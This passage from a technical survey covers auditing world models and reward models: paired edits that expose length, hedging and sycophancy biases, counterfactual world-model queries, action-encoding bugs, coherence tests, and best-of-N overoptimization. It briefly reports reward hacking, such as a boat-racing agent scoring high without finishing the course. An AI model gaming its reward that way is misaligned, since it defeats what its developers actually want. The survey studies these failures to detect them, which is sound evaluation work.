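Recorded actions cannot test a world model in states that a policy reaches only through its own actions. Singh trained some world models on the original recording, in which the robot never falls, and they almost never predicted a fall. Policies trained inside these models fell in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes of the physics simulation. Their imagined movements had drifted 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which optimisation favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

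The best low-compute test was to run the developers' trusted policy inside each world model before training a new policy. Two measures from this test, how well the policy followed its instructions and how much the outputs of the model's heads differed, had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79 with the walking scores, though not necessarily in that order. This was a secondary result, and all 19 models descend from the one released model, so the test may mostly measure how much each differs from that model. A team building its first world model may not have a trusted policy to run.

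The audit covers only one simulated robot with one gait. One independent researcher did the work with AI assistance, and nobody else has reproduced the results. The policies were also barely trained, and even the best policies from the released model and its compressed copies fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. The warning against one-step error is still well supported, because the reversal appeared on held-out data and in two of the three other network designs Singh tried.

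An auditor should measure error and coverage at the horizon used in policy training (100 steps for ANYmal) and well beyond it. At least one statistic should describe the whole path, and a motionless rollout should fail it. Poor results are a good reason to look for the fault before training a policy. Even after good results, the developer still has to train policies inside the model and test them outside it.

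## Changing one feature of an answer and scoring it again

Held-out choices can show that a reward model overrates longer answers, but not whether length itself is the cause. Because a reward model will score any text, an auditor can test this by taking one answer, changing its length and as little else as possible, and comparing the two scores. This conditional query works equally well for tone, stated confidence or the order of options.

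### The average of paired differences

For each of n questions xᵢ, the auditor prepares two versions of the same answer, yᵢ⁺ with the feature and yᵢ⁻ without it. The estimated effect of the feature is

effect = (1/n) Σ [r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in scores into an expected win rate, so if a feature adds 0.4 points, the version with it should beat the version without it about 60% of the time.

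Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across answers, while the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√400, or 0.075 points. Comparing 400 answers that have the feature with 400 unrelated answers that lack it would give a standard error of about 0.28.

A feature's average effect on the score can be near zero because its effects on different answers cancel. A good reward model might lower the score of a right answer for hedging and raise the score of a wrong answer for it, and the average effect could then match that of a model whose scores don't depend on hedging. Adding a feature to answers that lack it may also change the score by a different amount than removing it from answers that have it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore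 estimates these two effects separately as well as together.

### Why a correlation answers a different question

Comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers would be easier, but a difference between them may not be caused by length. Suppose a reward model gives right answers two points more than wrong ones and ignores length. If 80% of the long answers are right but only 40% of the short ones are, the long answers will score 0.8 points higher on average, even though padding a short answer would not raise its score.

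On real reward models, Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons of averages produced much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewritten pairs did, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it. They also tested a model whose developers had tried to correct several biases, including length, in another of the tested models. With rewritten pairs, the improvement on length looked smaller than it first had, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

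### When a rewrite changes too much

Auditors need hundreds of edited answers, so they usually have a language model write them. The model often changes more than it was asked to. Reber and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had told it to change.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For an answer that has the feature, the language model first removes the feature and then puts it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out:

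single rewrite: r(original) − r(feature removed)

double rewrite: r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)

If an answer lacks the feature, the language model first adds it and then removes it. The model has rewritten both texts in the double comparison, so neither has typos.

In one test, the researchers chose a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, which also removed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from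 the simple comparison and the single rewrite became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a language model is likely to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. A second rewrite doesn't remove this difference. Some features also make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

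Neutral pairs avoid some of these problems. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) take two answers to one question, place them under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. They use these pairs for training, but an auditor could use them as a test. If the longer answer keeps scoring higher under unrelated questions, its relevance can't be the reason. The test addresses a condition that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, that a score should not depend on features such as length when quality stays the same. But off-topic answers are unusual, and a model that passes on them may still fail on relevant ones.

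A person also has to read a sample of the edits. In *UNMASK*, a study of text classifiers (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a reviewer read 100 edits that a language model had already approved. The correct label still applied in 94 of them, and the edit had removed the intended feature in 98. If 6% of the edits in an audit also make the answer worse by three points, they shift the average by 0.18 points, which could look like a small bias.

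### Length, hedging and flattery in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five reward models. Four were recent and ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words and a padded version of the right answer of about 477 words. The hedging test used four sets of questions and began the right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The sycophancy test added a wrong suggestion to the user's message and counted only questions the reward model had got right without it.

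| Reward model | Short right answer beats wrong one | Padded right answer beats wrong one | Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged | Agrees with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
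| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but it usually chose the right one once padding had made it longer. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they selected training data to remove the preference for length. Some of the drop may instead come from mistakes in the padded answers, since a fairly small language model padded them in a single rewrite. Readers may also dislike padding, but that would not justify choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

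The results for hedging are harder to defend. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the recent models scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time. They did so even on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, so the penalty barely depended on whether the model could identify the right answer. Hedging usually lowered the scores of wrong answers too, except on one set of general questions, where the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

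The sycophancy test changes the question rather than the answer, so it measures how the score responds to context. It also picks up some instability that deference to the user can't explain. When the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa chose it only 60% of the time, although it had chosen it every time without the suggestion. The AllenAI model's results look much more like deference. It chose the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, and followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time.

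Fein and colleagues also report two biases that they consider new in reward models, one of which concerns the order of the options in a question. They moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. On mathematics questions, it was 8 to 17 percentage points for the recent models and 28 for DeBERTa. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was at most about 5 points for the recent models. When the question listed the options in a sentence, the recent models tended to do better if the correct one came first, and DeBERTa did better if it came last.

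The other new bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models, then tested whether a reward model gave higher scores to answers that were unusually probable under one language model compared with the other nine. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. The researchers did not edit the style of any answer, so the reward models may have responded to quality that happened to accompany a style. If the bias is real, it could partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies from reward models built on the same language model as the policy.

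### Searching for biases that nobody has named

A paired edit can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest features. The model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes features that might explain the difference in score, such as "uses bullet points". A second language model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if adding the feature raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's. The researchers use these results to train the first model to make proposals that pass.

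After this training, between 38% and 48% of proposals passed, depending on the models, compared with 35% to 38% for proposals from GPT-4o. The test checks only the direction of the changes, so two edits that moved the scores up or down at random would pass a quarter of the time. It also uses single rewrites. In one example, the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context, and the question was why cattle can fly. The edit placed "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of a muddled answer that seemed to imply cattle have wings, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so the gain doesn't show that the reward model rewards directness. Language models that judged the edits still gave them an average of more than nine out of ten.

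To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a proposal only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice on that pair. Another language model merged the survivors into six candidates:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details
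- covering neighbouring topics nobody asked about
- assertive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

The last candidate, stating doubt as a precise figure, seemed to raise scores in one study, while vague hedging lowered them in the other, though the two studies used different reward models. All six are still only candidates, because one person's choice may be a mistake and a disagreement with it doesn't prove a bias. A sample of 50 pairs is also small enough that a feature found in 2% of pairs would be missing from it 36% of the time.

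UNMASK starts from the data instead. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and writes possible patterns as short programs, such as "the response has more than 300 words", much as CriticAL does for statistical models. Ordinary code then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. UNMASK keeps a pattern if the association is strong, remains significant after a correction for the number of tests, and appears again in held-out data.

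A trained model may not use a statistical pattern found in the data, so a further stage edits the pattern out and measures the change in the model's prediction. On a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later version, relied on six. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect on BERT's predictions.

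Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the statistical stage to RewardBench 2, where it found several familiar patterns without being set up to look for them. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, the odds that an answer was a rejected one were 6.4 times as high if it had more than 300 words. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" made the odds of being the chosen answer 23 times as high. A reward model could therefore earn part of its benchmark score by favouring short answers or a stock phrase. The strongest pattern, with odds 161 times as high, was refusing a request that involved personal information. This is not necessarily a fault, because refusing is often the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model at this stage, so the patterns describe only the benchmark, not any model's behaviour.

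### What it means to find nothing

UNMASK tried 95 candidate patterns on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, and none was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that there may be no surface pattern, or there may be one that their short programs can't express. For example, a bias towards a certain topic or style is hard to write as a simple rule.

A real pattern may also be too weak to detect. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of 200 chosen answers and 10% of 200 rejected ones, an odds ratio of 2.25. This difference would usually be significant if it were tested alone. If it is the only real pattern among 95 tested, its p-value must be below about 0.0005, and the search would miss it roughly three times in four.

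Edits can miss an effect for the same reason. One pattern in the sentence task had an odds ratio of 10 in the data, yet removing it had no significant effect on either classifier. That test used only 27 edited examples, and the researchers estimated that it had about a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. An auditor who finds no significant effect should therefore report an interval. For an estimate of 0.02 points, an interval from −0.05 to 0.09 rules out a large effect, but one from −1 to 1 does not.

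The null result for precise instructions is also not evidence about a reward model trained on other data. Such a model may have learned a bias from that data and may apply it to these answers too.

### A neutral score that still selects longer answers

Even a precise estimate of zero effect doesn't mean that the feature will stay as common as it was. In the earlier example, the reward model scores only correctness, and 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are right. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are long. A paired edit that changes only length doesn't change the score.

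Now the developer draws 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random between ties. At least one of the 16 is almost certain to be right, so the developer almost always keeps a right answer. Out of every 100 answers, 40 are long and right and 20 are short and right, so two thirds of the selected answers are long, up from half before selection. A policy trained to imitate the selected answers will therefore write more long answers.

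Here the paired edit correctly predicts that padding an answer will not raise its score, while the correlation between score and length predicts that selection will favour long answers. Fein and colleagues measured this correlation among 64 answers to the same prompt, and its absolute value averaged 0.10 across their five reward models. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, the highest of 64 scores lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The length of the selected answer would then differ from the average by about 0.23 standard deviations, whether or not length itself affects the score. Reber and colleagues leave open how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a policy trained with it, but in the example above, answers get longer even though the reward model has zero sensitivity to length.

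The reward model in this example already ignores length, so if a developer sees answers growing longer, retraining it to do so wouldn't help. To check whether correctness explains the change, the developer can compare the selected answers with correct answers drawn at random from the policy. Here, two thirds of the answers in both groups are long, which is consistent with selection for correctness alone. If 80% of the selected answers were long, something other than correctness would be affecting the choice.

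## Asking a world model what would follow from a different action or assumption

An auditor can check a reward model by editing an answer and scoring it again. Similarly, an auditor can check a world model by changing the action, or an assumption about the situation, and seeing how the prediction changes. But a question such as "what if the robot had gone slowly?" has more than one meaning, and a world model can be right under one meaning and wrong under another.

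### Observing, doing and what would have happened

Suppose an operator drives a delivery robot through a warehouse 1,000 times, and the floor is wet on half of the trips. The operator sees this and usually slows down, but the robot's recordings don't show the water.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18 falls in 450 trips (4%) | 20 falls in 50 trips (40%) | 38 falls in 500 trips (7.6%) |
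| Slow | 1 fall in 50 trips (2%) | 90 falls in 450 trips (20%) | 91 falls in 500 trips (18.2%) |

A world model trained on these recordings will predict a fall on 7.6% of fast trips and 18.2% of slow ones. Those are the correct observational probabilities, meaning the chance of a fall given that we see the robot moving at that speed. Slow trips have more falls because slow movement is a sign of a wet floor. A planner needs the interventional probabilities, meaning the chance of a fall if we make the robot move at that speed. Half of the trips are then wet at either speed, so the risk is 11% when slow and 22% when fast. A planner that relied on the model would drive fast and have twice as many falls as if it drove slowly. More recordings of the same operator would match the model's predictions, so replaying them can't reveal the mistake.

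*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), released in November, gives the conditions under which a model learns to predict the effects of interventions from ordinary training. The recorded actions must depend only on the model's inputs and chance, and they must include the actions the planner will consider. In the warehouse, the developer could meet the first condition by recording the state of the floor as an input or by letting the robot pick its speed at random.

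Even data from random actions doesn't answer a counterfactual question about what would have happened on a past trip if the robot had acted differently. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, and on either side a gust knocks it over half the time. In one building, a gust hits both sides on half the trips and neither side on the rest. In another, a gust hits exactly one side on every trip, chosen at random. If the robot went left and fell, it would also have fallen on the right in the first building, but it would have stayed up in the second. Recordings from the two buildings show the same pattern of falls because the robot passes only one side on each trip.

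*Counterfactual World Models* proves in general that a model may reproduce the outcomes of every action perfectly and still wrongly match the outcomes of one action to those of another. More data or a larger network doesn't fix this problem.

### Estimating what another action would have done

Any answer to a counterfactual question therefore needs an assumption that the recordings can't confirm. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and the current do. Over a short step their effects nearly add up, so the disturbance would have shifted the outcome by about the same amount whatever the action. The estimate for another action a′ is

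outcome(a′) ≈ observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a),

where a is the action taken and μ is the world model's ordinary prediction.

For example, the model predicts that a boat will end up 10 metres north of its start if it steers north, and 10 metres east if it steers east. The boat steers north and arrives 10 metres north and 3 metres east. The rule attributes the extra 3 metres to the current and estimates that the boat would have ended up 13 metres east if it had steered east.

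The rule gives the wrong answer for a worn motor that delivers an unknown fraction of each command. Suppose motors deliver 80% on average and this one delivers 50%. A command to move 10 metres produces 5 metres instead of the predicted 8. For a command of 20 metres, the rule gives 5 + 16 − 8 = 13 metres, but the true answer is 10.

A ratio measures how badly a system breaks the assumption:

ρ = variance of [outcome(a′) − outcome(a)] / variance of outcome(a′).

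Both outcomes must come from the same disturbance. If the average predictions are exact, the rule is perfect when ρ is 0 and worse than ignoring the observed outcome when ρ exceeds 1. ρ is 0 in the building where gusts sweep both sides and 4 in the other building. Since the recordings from the two buildings are identical, an auditor can't calculate ρ from them and needs a simulator or paired trials.

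The paper lists seven conditions for using the rule:

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions depend only on the model's inputs and chance | An autopilot using the same camera | A skipper who feels the current and steers against it |
| Recordings cover the action in question | Random use of the whole rudder range | A question about a hard turn when nobody made one |
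| The disturbance adds its own force | A gust pushing a drone | A worn motor |
| The step includes no impact or saturation | An arm moving freely in air | A ball hitting a wall |
| The step is short enough | Control many times a second | A long horizon |
| The inputs determine how the system responds | Several images, which reveal speed | One image of a fast-moving object |
| The measured quantity distinguishes disturbances | Position | Raw pixels |

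Recordings can show missing actions and some faults, such as the worn motor, but they can't confirm that the skipper ignored the current or that ρ is small.

The researchers tested the rule on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict a compressed description of the next camera image instead of its pixels. They used simulators, which can replay an event with the same disturbance but a different action to give the true outcome. In four environments, ordinary predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true outcomes. The rule raised this to 86–96% when the researchers applied it to physical quantities, such as joint angles, that a second network read from the JEPA's output. A predictor that used the true simulator but not the observed outcome explained only about 50%.

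The failures also matched the theory. When a hidden fault scaled the commands to a robot hand, the rule did worse than always guessing the average outcome, while the uncorrected predictions still explained about 41%. In a block-pushing task where contact depended on the disturbance, the rule did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with the simulator's own average predictions. All the evidence comes from simulation, and two of the seven environments failed the researchers' criteria for recovering the relevant quantities or the disturbance from images.

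In the block-pushing task, choosing the network with the lowest prediction error gave a less accurate estimate of the effect of the pusher's action. If an auditor needs to know the effect of an action, it is better to measure the error in the predicted difference between actions.

### Whether the model receives the intended action

An interventional query also fails if the model doesn't receive the action the auditor meant. The late joint commands in ANYmal's evaluation code were a simple case. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) reports a more complicated case in Navigation World Models, a system that predicts a robot's future camera images from past images and its movements.

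The training code and the rollout code turned the same movement into different numbers. The training code described each movement relative to the robot's heading at that moment, while the rollout code used its heading at the start of the run. The training code also added a constant to every movement, but the rollout code added one only to the first. When the robot's total turn passed 180 degrees, the rollout code produced a false jump of 360 degrees. The two programs agreed on the first movement, so a one-step test would have missed these differences.

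Apon and colleagues gave the same trained network correctly encoded actions. Over 150 recorded runs of 16 seconds, its average image error fell 42%, from 0.240 to 0.139, without any retraining. The predictions also followed the actions better. For each of 50 runs, the researchers generated one future from the run's own actions and four from the actions of other runs, then checked which came closest to the real image at 16 seconds. The future generated from the run's own actions was closest in 15 runs before the encoding was corrected and 40 runs afterward, compared with 10 expected by chance.

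The repair also changed comparisons between models. In an exploratory analysis of five versions of the system, the top-ranked version dropped to fourth. Two of three rival systems lost their measured lead, and the third kept a smaller one. Correcting only the missing constant increased the error, so a developer who fixed that fault alone and retested might well have undone the fix.

On two other data sets, the repair hardly mattered, and replacing a run's actions with another run's changed the images about as much as changing the random seed did. Comparing those two changes is a good first test for any world model that produces images, because a model whose predictions barely depend on actions gives a planner little information about them. Better images also didn't measurably improve navigation decisions in a small simulated test.

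Apon and colleagues built a tool, ActRosetta, that sends test movements through two programs and tries to identify each difference between them. In its final test, it detected all 91 mismatched pairs of programs and identified the differences exactly in 73. Random test movements alone detected 90, so finding a mismatch was easier than explaining it. In a survey of 40 public code repositories, a plain comparison of outputs found five mismatches, and ActRosetta could not identify the cause of any of them.

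### Tests with a known answer

Once the model receives the actions correctly, the auditor needs cases with a known correct response. Games and street maps provide them, because their rules determine which moves are legal in every state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two tests based on these rules. In the compression test, two histories lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the two histories lead to different states, and the model should allow the continuations that tell those states apart.

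A variant of Connect 4 shows why predicting legal moves is not enough. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability contains no information about the board, yet it picks a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. It fails the distinction test because it makes the same predictions for two boards even when a column will fill up sooner on one than on the other.

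For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. The state was the current intersection and the destination. They then forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

| Routes used for training | Legal next turns | Pairs of histories with the same state treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
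|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each network's routes were valid. The networks trained on sensible routes had learned little about the streets that such routes avoid, and they failed as soon as a detour put them there. Random walks covered the streets much better. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where a network trained on random games passed both tests and one trained on championship games failed them.

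These networks are now outdated, as is the version of GPT-4 in the study, which solved every seating puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The tests are still useful wherever someone can write down the states and rules. For example, an auditor could bring a simulated robot to the same position and speed by two routes and compare the world model's predictions from there.

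The follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examines how a model learns a new task. Their inductive bias probe starts from a suspected description of the state. For planets, this consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers then do the following:

1. They generate many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. For a board game, they might give each board a random label of 0 or 1.
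2. They train a fresh copy of the model briefly on each data set.
3. They compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

Many functions fit a small data set, so no single prediction has to be right. The probe tests for a pattern across all the predictions.

The researchers applied it to a network trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Yet on 100 small tasks based on the Newtonian state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. When they trained the network to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its output, they got a different, meaningless formula for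 each of five samples of solar systems. With a comparison model that received the true state, they got Newton's law every time.

In Othello, networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. A failed probe shows that brief training on a new task doesn't make use of information about the state, but the network may still contain that information. This failure matters more to a developer who plans to adapt a world model to new tasks than to one who will use it exactly as trained.

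### Coherence tests

Often no one has the true answer, as with forecasts of distant events. An auditor can still test whether a model's answers are compatible with each other. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.4 and event B a probability of 0.3. On the assumption that A happens, it gives B a probability of 0.5, and on the assumption that B happens, it gives A 0.8. The laws of probability require

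P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. At least one of the four answers is wrong, but the test can't identify which. Raising P(B | A) to 0.6 would remove the conflict, and so would lowering P(A | B) to two thirds. The rule covers what we should expect on learning that A has happened. It doesn't apply to the effect of bringing A about, so it can't replace tests of a model's response to actions.

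Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The auditor finds inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody can determine the answers themselves, and looks for outputs that violate that relation. For example, rotating a chess position without pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning. The superhuman chess program Leela Chess Zero usually gave consistent evaluations, but rotating or mirroring a position occasionally changed its estimate of the chance of winning by as much as 69%. A search that targeted large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

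In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's forecasts strongly violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. In 58.8%, they strongly violated the conditional probability rule from the example above. These rates are not directly comparable, because a gap had to exceed 0.2 to count in the first test but only 0.04 in the second. The gap in the example is exactly 0.04. Prompting GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question cut strong violations of the first rule to 2.9%, but strong violations of the second rose to 68.6%.

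Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether coherent forecasters are also accurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They checked forecasts against ten rules and measured incoherence under each rule as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can sell both bets and profit whoever wins. They compared this profit with each forecaster's Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts.

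| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-market questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How closely forecasters followed the rule for conditional probabilities predicted their accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on one set, those that followed the rule for opposites more closely tended to be less accurate. Some of the association between coherence and accuracy probably reflects general ability, since stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The study covered only a small group of forecasters, all now old, and left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

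In the most informative experiment, Paleka and colleagues directly made a model's forecasts more coherent by adjusting them to remove the bettor's profit on a chosen rule. The new forecasts obeyed that rule better, but they weren't reliably more accurate or reliably better at obeying the other rules. A model can also pass several of the tests by answering 50% to everything. Coherence is therefore useful for finding errors and perhaps for comparing models that nobody has trained to be coherent, but it would lose much of its value as a measure of accuracy if developers trained for it.

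### Valid models of the wrong game

The gap between coherence and truth is especially clear in world models that language models write as code. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on written descriptions of nine simple games. Each language model made three attempts per game to write a formal model listing the players, states, actions and the probability of every result, which produced 135 world models in total.

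Of the 135 generated models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checks that a model runs and is internally consistent (for example, that probabilities add up to one). But only 28 matched the researchers' reference model exactly. Structural agreement averaged 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score combines how much of the reference a generated model reproduces with how much of the generated model the reference supports. All 135 models passed an automated checklist of required and forbidden content, so the checklist was no more help than the mechanical audit.

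A model can differ from the reference without being wrong, because there may be several reasonable ways to formalise a game, and the score falls even if a model only splits one state into two. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions left more room for interpretation. Djaffal and colleagues compared only the first three steps of each game and did not test how the differences affect planning.

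But some of the differences were clearly errors. All 27 models written by Claude Opus 5 passed the mechanical audit, but they had the lowest average agreement, 0.171, mostly because they added structure. In a bidding game, one of them included bids that the instructions had ruled out and grew to 101 states. A planner could search that model without error and still choose a bid that the real game doesn't allow.

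## The highest scores a reward model gives

Held-out choices and edited answers test a reward model mostly on ordinary answers. But as N grows, best-of-N selection depends on a smaller and smaller share of answers, those with the highest scores, and errors in those scores can make the selected answers worse.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton named this problem overoptimization in 2022. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) summarises their finding that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered performance on the true objective. In an older example, an agent trained on a poorly chosen reward in a boat-racing video game got a high score without completing the course.

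### From score ranks to quality

Best-of-N is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how errors in the highest scores affect the result. Suppose a policy generates many answers to one prompt. An answer's score quantile u is the share of those answers that score below it, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that quantile.

Now draw N answers at random. An answer at quantile u beats each of the other N − 1 with probability u, so it beats all of them with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers may be the winner, and quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The winner's quantile therefore has density N u^(N−1), and the average quality of the selected answer is

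V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds an audit on this already known identity. The chance that the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^N. At N = 64, nearly half of selections (47%) come from that 1%.

Suppose answers below the 99th percentile of reward score have quality 0.6 and those above it have quality 0.2. The drop lowers the average quality of all answers by only 0.004, but at large N the selected answer will usually have quality 0.2. In a more realistic case, quality rises steadily from 0.4 at the lowest scores to 0.8 near the 99th percentile, then drops to 0.2.

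| N | Selections from the top 1% | V(N), flat then drops | V(N), rises then drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the second case, a developer who tested only up to N = 8 would see steady improvement and might well decide to draw more answers.

The effect of one more draw is

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

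A new answer changes the outcome only if it scores higher than the current best, and quality then changes by the difference in Q between the two. The factor u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N+1), so when N is about 99, faults near the 99th percentile have the most influence on the next draw. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't have more peaks and troughs than Q(u). So if answers start to get worse as N grows, quality must fall somewhere as the score rises.

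Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so dividing all scores by a constant to correct overconfidence doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects.

### How the errors' tail sets the limit

Whether quality falls at the top depends on what kinds of error produce very high scores. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. For simplicity, let quality be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. A good answer needs an error of s − 1 to score s, while a bad answer needs an error of s. If f is the density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives

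odds that the answer is good = prior odds × f(s − 1) / f(s).

The ratio depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table shows the chance that an answer is good, assuming half of all answers are good.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 20 | Quality as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 99% | Almost 100% | Keeps improving towards the maximum |
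| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | Reaches a plateau |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 68% | 55% | Rises, then returns to the average |

With Gaussian errors, the larger error a bad answer needs becomes less and less plausible as the score rises. With Laplace errors, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, so a higher score eventually provides no further evidence. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, an error of 20 is nearly as likely as one of 19, so an extreme score provides almost no evidence about quality. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding limits for any bounded quality.

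Gaussian errors still make improvement slow, because the largest of N such errors grows only in proportion to √(log N). Heavy-tailed errors can reverse the gains at small N. If good and bad answers are equally common and the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best N is 11.

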